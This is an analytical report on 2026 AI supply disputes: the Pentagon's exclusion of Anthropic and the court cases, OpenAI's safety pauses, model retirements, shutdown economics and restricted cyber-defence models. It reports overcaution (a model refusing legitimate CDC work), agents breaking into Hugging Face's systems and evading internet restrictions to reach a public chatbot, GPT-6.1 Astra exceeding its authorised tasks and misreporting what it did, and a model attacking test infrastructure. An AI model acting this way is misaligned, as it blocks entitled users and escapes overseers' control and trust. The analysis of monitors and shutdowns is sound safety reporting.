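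Anthropic could answer that any company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and that the department could buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from specified federal contracts on national-security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that national defence needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

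### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

President Trump posted an order at 3:47 pm on the Friday telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between its military contracts and Anthropic, a customer in which it had invested. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed so broad a ban.

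Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of fears that foreign enemies would sabotage military computers, and covers the department's national-security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond first, but Hegseth found an urgent national-security interest in acting immediately, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

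On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable national-security threat. Negotiations continued, and on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What a developer can change after delivery

Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's technical case. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

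The first warning would be reasonable for a bank that uses a model through the developer's own servers. With Claude Gov, Anthropic instead trained a version and gave it to the department or a prime contractor. The department and its cloud suppliers then tested the model on prompts that imitated real work, compared its answers with those of other models and people, and decided whether to approve it.

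After approval, Anthropic had no access to the running model and could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so its abilities could not drift. One monitoring program scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was therefore only a contractual promise, and Anthropic would have had no technical means of noticing if an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose.

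Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government did not rebut it. MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reported in May that the company accused the department of having "abandoned" part of its argument. Anthropic won on the question of a remote off switch because the government, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), gave up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

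The government's remaining argument was that a developer chooses, before delivery, what a model learns to refuse, and could build in a restriction without telling the customer. The majority of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted this. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

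The majority pointed to occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users. In the California case, government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The incident is weak evidence of how Claude Gov, a different product, would have behaved in a military system. But it shows that training can unintentionally make a model refuse legitimate official work.

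Testing offers some protection, since the department can reject a version that refuses a task. But testers can only try the prompts they think of, and a developer could hide a behaviour by making it appear only in rare circumstances. This weakness applies to every developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic rested on its distrust of the company.

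The point about updates is stronger over a longer period. The department could keep an approved version of Claude indefinitely, and Anthropic could do nothing to it. But that version would soon be weaker than the models available to other armed forces. To keep up, the military would have to go back to the developer, which decides how each new version behaves and whether to supply it. This dependence builds up over months, however, which leaves time to test the new version or find another supplier. Lin similarly found that worries about future models created no emergency, because the department controlled when it installed them.

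### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, which remained in force. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

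The final rulings divided the same way. The statutes are similar, but their definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in two important phrases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
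| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Source | Judge Lin | National Law Review |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain, as the statute requires, why less intrusive measures would not work. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules. The government replied that Anthropic might then remain in military systems as a supplier to another contractor. But Michael had not mentioned that concern in his memorandum, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded companies.

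The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier's motive doesn't matter, and training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation.

This interpretation fits the words of the statute, but it is broad. Every software company arranges how its product works, and many build in limits on what customers can do. Anthropic argued in its petition that the law would now presumptively reach every government contractor. To answer this, the majority would have to rely on the statute's other condition, that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security. That condition is a weaker limit if courts largely accept the Secretary's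 judgement of what is necessary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made this objection in her dissent, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national-security threat. In her view, Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

The wording of the statutes does not fully explain why the courts disagreed, because both also considered the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

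There is good evidence for each account. On 24 February Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected the term, and he carried out the threat after it did, which supports the majority's account. But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also told Lin that the department feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, which suggests that accepting the term might not have removed the supposed danger. Anthropic's refusal explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin's account of that broader punishment is more convincing.

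The courts also disagreed about due process. Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because officials had shown no emergency. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough. Anthropic said in its petition that the judges had excused procedural shortcomings by reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

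Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no relevant action. She also said that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. Anthropic accepted this point in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), telling the D.C. Circuit that it was not trying to force the department to do business with the company.

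On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by all its active judges. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by then.

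### What removal required

On 5 March the department's Chief Information Officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The order also required officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

The department therefore planned to keep using, for up to six months, a model it had just called an urgent danger. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to provide its services during that time. Anthropic called this a contradiction in its request for a stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department probably planned the transition period because it depended on Claude too heavily to remove it immediately during a conflict. The period was sensible for that reason, but it weakens the claim that the danger was too urgent to give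 Anthropic a hearing first.

Contractors had to work out what the ban covered. Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only where they used Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. Regulations under section 3252 also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to its contract. On this reading, a shipbuilder could keep using Claude for its own payroll but not in software it delivers to the Navy.

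Many cases are less clear. If a programmer used Claude to write part of a military product, the finished software may contain no Anthropic model. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance about such work, and that some would have to redesign their products to keep their military contracts. They described cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". The associations were supporting Anthropic in court, and the passage Lin quoted gave no total cost, but such disruption is plausible. A contractor must first find every place where it or its suppliers use Claude, and many companies have no list of these uses.

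Lin's ruling did not free these contractors from the section 4713 ban. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence suppliers to treat the ban as an active requirement and to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. In practice, the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of military contracts.

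The department claimed, according to Fortune, that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude by June. This is still the best available measure of progress, but it doesn't show whether the replacements worked as well.

### The replacement suppliers

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic's executives three days earlier that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised the same concerns.

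The terms may have been less one-sided than this suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #158*, a commentator's newsletter, said the department had made concessions on surveillance and was letting OpenAI choose its own technical safeguards and refuse requests. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". If Mowshowitz was right, OpenAI kept a power very similar to the one that the D.C. Circuit later treated as a risk when Anthropic held it. Since both companies could train a model to refuse, the difference would then lie in how the department regarded each of them.

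Google also signed a contract with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* relayed a complaint about it from Andreas Kirsch, who was campaigning for union recognition at Google DeepMind. Kirsch said the contract was worded so loosely that the Pentagon could do what it wanted, and that Google had signed it despite a letter from 600 employees. This is a critic's account reported second-hand, so it is poor evidence of the actual terms.

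Having several suppliers makes the department less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them. But each supplier still controls how the next version of its model behaves, and the department must repeat its testing for every model it adopts.

### The order to civilian agencies

The President's order also reached agencies that had no part in the dispute. On the same Friday, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service through which agencies use AI, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received an internal instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed the models from its systems and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks.

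The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. Here the order interrupted projects as well as access to the models, although Lin did not record how long the projects stopped or what they lost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to authorise Claude.

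The speed of these removals suggests that many civilian users could manage without the model, at least for a while. It may also mean that officials were more afraid of defying the President than of losing useful software. On 2 March, during the shutdown, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no ready list of the tasks that would fail.

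The disruption spread to the agencies' suppliers. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or fears about the government's actions.

Lin's March injunction blocked the government-wide order, and her August judgment made the block permanent. Agencies did not have to start buying Claude again, but they could not rely on the President's order to justify refusing. News reports in April had already described the National Security Agency and NASA as deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

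### Who answers for a military decision

Both sides agreed that the armed forces make military decisions. Amodei said so in his statement of 26 February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the same view when he spoke to employees about US strikes on Iran and an operation in Venezuela. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he told them, according to a CNBC transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

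US policy is most explicit about weapons. The 2023 version of the department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate autonomous weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, which is one reason a promise of lawful use did not satisfy Anthropic.

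The directive offers less guidance on a model that summarises intelligence for an officer, because such a model is not a weapon. The officer and the chain of command remain responsible for any attack they order, as they would be after reading a human analyst's report. An "all lawful uses" clause reinforces this division of responsibility by letting the department decide which uses are lawful. The clause does not settle what the developer owes if its model summarises the intelligence incorrectly. Nor did the two court cases, which concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier.

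Anthropic would also have difficulty investigating such an error. The separation that prevents it from interfering with Claude Gov also prevents it from seeing the prompts, so the department and its contractors would hold the records that could show what went wrong. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. A developer in Anthropic's position could report only the failures that its military customer chose to disclose.

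## When a developer pauses, retires or cuts off a model

Governments forced both of the withdrawals described so far. A developer can also stop a model for its own reasons. In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice over safety problems, shelved a model it had planned to release, retired an older one from two of its products, and told a large customer that its supply would end. Of these actions, only the retirement took a model away from people already using it.

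### The August and September pauses

The first pause came after OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then checked each research job before letting it resume.

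OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training system rewards good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

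OpenAI described stopping only research and development work. Customers had to wait longer for Astra, but neither post mentions any interruption to the models they already had. OpenAI said the safeguards had come at "great cost" but didn't give a total. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million.

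The second pause began after an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause instead to agents that had probed government websites. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training, evaluation and "tool-based use" of its most capable models.

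That phrase could easily alarm customers, since business agents use tools all day. But according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later said that on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it had resumed training and "internal inference". Inference means running a trained model, so the pause seems to have affected OpenAI's own use of its models but not customers' access.

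OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then closed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company did not announce the restart until 23 October. A customer trying to judge whether its supplier was in trouble would therefore have believed for three weeks that training was still on hold.

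### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the first Astra model in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved the new version on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised task without checking back, and had failed to report accurately what it had done.

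The reason for the failure matters to anyone who wants a model to work unattended. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A business wants an agent that keeps trying, but the same persistence can lead it to look for ways around restrictions.

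Nobody lost a working service because of the decision. A company that had planned a project around the October release had to change its plans, but this is a much smaller problem than replacing software it already uses.

The safety work affected customers more directly through the monitors on the Astra model that OpenAI did release. These classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may then prompt the user to review the action before the model continues, while a task sent through the API just stops.

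OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Each stop affects one task and may be easy to fix, but it happens without notice.

### The retirement of GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex but kept it in the API. When a model is retired, most ChatGPT users can choose another and get used to slightly different answers. Replacing a model in software is harder because a program may expect output in a particular format, and its makers may have spent months adjusting their instructions to suit one model. Keeping GPT-5.5 in the API gave them time to test a replacement while the original was still running.

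An insurer's analysts might follow an approved procedure that relies on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. With the model now available only through the API, they would need software to connect to it, which would take a programmer to build and perhaps another round of approval. Customers therefore need to know which product, as well as which model, a promise of continued access covers.

### The threatened cut-off of Cursor

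Cursor is a programming tool whose users can choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply any new ones in the meantime.

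OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. That notice came to 76 days. The proposed date was exactly 90 days after the takeover, so the contract may have set a 90-day limit.

OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to control how customers used Astra. This is a reasonable argument for withholding Astra from a customer with that record.

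OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision, because Codex competes with Cursor. The research firm IDC said in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart, since refusing new models to Cursor would both limit misuse and make Codex more attractive.

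The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the deal included stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company has explained what the protections are.

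Musk's record had not changed between August and December. OpenAI could argue that the new protections made trust less necessary, and it may be right. Clubic also relayed speculation by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion.

Programmers who ignored the August notice lost only the newest models for about three months, while those who took it seriously may have spent the autumn moving their work unnecessarily. IDC noted that they could instead keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API accounts. But access through Cursor's own service depended on two companies. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Cursor could have chosen to end the arrangement earlier.

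### Why dependence makes a safety shutdown harder

OpenAI could pause its research without interrupting anyone's payments or access to medical records. Shutting down a model that customers depend on is a harder decision. Suppose a developer thinks a model has probability *p* of being dangerous. If the model is dangerous, shutting it down prevents harm *H*. Either way, the shutdown causes harm *C* to the people who rely on it. By this simple calculation, the developer should shut the model down if *pH* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C/H*.

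Suppose a developer suspects that a model poses a danger that would cost $10 billion. If the model mostly drafts emails and a shutdown would cost $10 million, the developer should act on a 0.1% chance that the danger is real. If hospitals and payment systems rely on the same model and a shutdown would cost $1 billion, the developer should wait until the chance reaches 10%. The threshold is a hundred times higher in the second case, even though the evidence of danger is the same.

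*H* can also rise as dependence grows, since a faulty model does more damage in a hospital than in an email program. If *H* and the damage from a shutdown grew at the same rate, the threshold would stay where it was. This is a good objection when the danger is a fault in the model's own work, but it is weaker when the danger comes from elsewhere. A bank's use of a model to screen payments doesn't increase the damage a stranger could do by using the same model to attack a power grid, but it does increase the damage from shutting the model down.

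The two government cases fit this pattern. Fable 5, which was three days old, went offline within hours, while the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude after almost two years of use. The alleged dangers differed, so the comparison is loose.

The developer's incentives may raise the threshold for a shutdown. It loses revenue during a shutdown and may lose customers permanently to a rival, while much of the harm from leaving a dangerous model running would fall on other people. The public can also see a shutdown immediately, and if the danger never materialises, the shutdown looks like a false alarm. Competition affects even internal pauses. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it rolled this commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios.

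OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. It stopped valuable work twice in three months and gave up a planned release just before its annual developer conference. But it made all these decisions before customers had come to rely on the models, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found the same problems in a model that thousands of businesses had been using for a year.

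### Staged release, standby models and rehearsed shutdowns

Developers can reduce *C* in three ways. They can release a model in stages, so that few people depend on it while problems are most likely to emerge. They can keep older versions ready to take over. They can also practise shutting models down, so that they and their customers know what will happen. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports each of these to a different degree.

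Staged release has the best record. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at the last stage before public release, so customers lost almost nothing. It also gave a small group of testers access to the first Astra model's advanced cyber abilities before offering them to more defenders. These were relatively easy cases, because the problems appeared in tests. Some faults will appear only after millions of people have used a model in ways testers never tried. Staging limits the damage from these faults only if each stage lasts long enough to reveal them, and customers who want the new model will press for shorter stages.

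A developer can keep an older model available as a standby. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-5.5 running for programmers after removing it from its consumer products. If OpenAI had to withdraw a newer model, a company that had kept its software compatible with GPT-5.5 could switch back quickly, but OpenAI would need enough spare machines to serve everyone who switched at once.

An older model isn't always safer, either. OpenAI tested whether its models, when given very difficult cyber tasks, would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On that evidence, going back from Astra to Sol would mean using the less obedient model. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than either Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised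 attacks in simulations. A developer that has to choose a standby quickly may therefore have conflicting test results about which model is safer.

The Cursor dispute also shows that when a developer ends its relationship with a customer, the customer loses access to all of that developer's models, including any on standby. A long notice period protected Cursor's users, as did the tool's existing support for other companies' models. Staging and rehearsals would have made little difference.

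There is less evidence about rehearsed shutdowns, and the September incident is not very encouraging. In August OpenAI had set out a procedure for alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. The alert may not have fallen into the most urgent category. Even so, this was a training run on OpenAI's own machines, and no customers or hospitals were relying on it.

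Restarting took longer than stopping. After the July breach, OpenAI had to examine its research jobs one at a time, and the September pause lasted 11 days. A company that plans for a safety shutdown should therefore expect to run on its fallback for days or weeks. The Tribune reported that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before resuming in October, but OpenAI hasn't demonstrated that it can fully withdraw a model and have customers switch to something else.

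The monitors on Astra may provide some of this practice by accident. An API task can stop at any time, so a sensible programmer will write software that notices the interruption, saves the completed work and passes the rest to a person or another model. The same software would be useful if the whole model became unavailable, though it would still need a fallback with enough capacity.

### What a customer could claim

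Suppose the vendor of a bank's payment-screening software buys a model directly from its developer. One night the model goes offline for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 did in June. The vendor would check its contract for five terms: the notice required before a retirement, the developer's right to suspend service, the promised availability, the credit owed if availability falls short, and the treatment of government orders. Large customers often negotiate these terms, as Cursor did, so they vary from contract to contract.

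If the developer itself chose to retire the model to save money and broke a promise of notice, the vendor would have a strong claim. With 60 days' notice, the vendor could have tested a replacement, so it could claim the losses that notice would have prevented, up to any cap on damages in the contract.

If the developer acted for safety reasons, it would call the same event a suspension. Contracts for online services commonly allow immediate suspension when there is a security risk, and a developer that uses this right properly does not break its promise. The vendor would have to show that the facts did not fit the clause. For example, a right to suspend customers who break the rules would not obviously cover a defect in the model. But the developer would hold most of the evidence about the risk, including its test results and monitoring records.

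The promised availability would probably be worth less than the vendor expects. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the vendor pays $60,000 a month and the contract returns 30% of that when availability falls below 95%, the vendor would receive $18,000. If each day without screening cost it $100,000 in overtime and lost business, an 18-day outage would cost $1.8 million, or 100 times the credit. Many contracts make credits the only remedy for downtime, and some pay nothing for a suspension the contract permits.

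When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the company may promise only that its platform will respond to requests. If the platform responds promptly with a message that the model is no longer available, the company can argue that it kept its promise.

Higher payments would protect the vendor but make the developer more reluctant to stop a model it has doubts about. A better contract might let the developer stop immediately but require it to refund unused fees, offer any older version it still considers safe, and help the customer move. This would help the vendor without giving the developer a large financial reason to wait.

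If a government ordered the withdrawal, the vendor's claim against the developer would usually be weaker. Contracts often excuse a company that fails to perform because it has to obey the law. American courts generally do the same when a contract does not cover the situation, provided the company did not cause the problem. The vendor could still ask for a refund for the days of service it had paid for but not received.

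After the June order, an American vendor could have made two arguments against Anthropic. If David Sacks's disputed account was right, the vendor could have said that Anthropic's own conduct led to the order. It could also have argued that the order covered only foreign nationals and so did not require Anthropic to cut off an American company. Anthropic could have replied to the second argument that it had no reliable way to tell which of the vendor's users were American.

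The vendor could also challenge the government, as Legion LegalTech did. A court can set aside an unlawful order, but it does not ordinarily award compensation in this kind of case, and the 18 days would probably have passed before a judge ruled.

The bank would have its own claim against the vendor. If the vendor had promised uninterrupted screening with no exception for losing its model, it could owe the bank for the whole failure but recover only a credit from the developer. The vendor can avoid this by making the exceptions in the two contracts match, but the bank would then bear the loss.

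## Cyber defence with restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their models' strongest cyber abilities from most customers. They vet applicants and decide how much each one may do, so a defender may never get the model that a larger organisation uses every day. Those who get access can find flaws in their software far faster than before, but they also come to rely on a tool that the developer can deny them, in some cases after consulting the US government.

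### From a suspected flaw to a working patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit. A defender can search for vulnerabilities by giving a frontier model a program's source code and asking it to look for mistakes. The model may return hundreds of suspected flaws, some harmless or imaginary, so the defender has to confirm them. One way is to have the model write an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of the flaw, and run it against an isolated copy of the software. If the exploit works, the model drafts a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The defender checks that the exploit now fails and the rest of the software still works. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch.

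An attacker needs only the first two steps. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, had found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model also built an exploit that could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The exploit showed the library's maintainers that they needed a patch, but a criminal could have used it to steal passwords. Maintainers and criminals can use the same words to ask for proof that a flaw is real, so a safety classifier that sees only the request can't reliably tell them apart. Both developers therefore check who is asking.

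Several organisations found the model much faster than their previous methods. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, said one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A review of that size had previously taken a larger team several months.

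Repairs have gone more slowly than discovery. By 22 May Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Much of the customary 90 days for fixing them remained, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Even so, several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

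The later totals are much larger. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explained that the true number may be higher because the count came from surveys of only some partners. But unwire.hk noted that Anthropic had not published the share that the partners had fixed. Attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is fixed, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

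### What the UK's tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides some of the best independent evidence of what these models can do. In its capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a small test system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links many steps. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities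 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence of improvement, because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because a single success shows that a model can complete the range.

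Neither range had active defenders or security monitoring, so the results apply better to a poorly protected company than to a bank with round-the-clock security staff. The trend is still worrying. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly increase from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

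### Who gets access, and to what

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also opened Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

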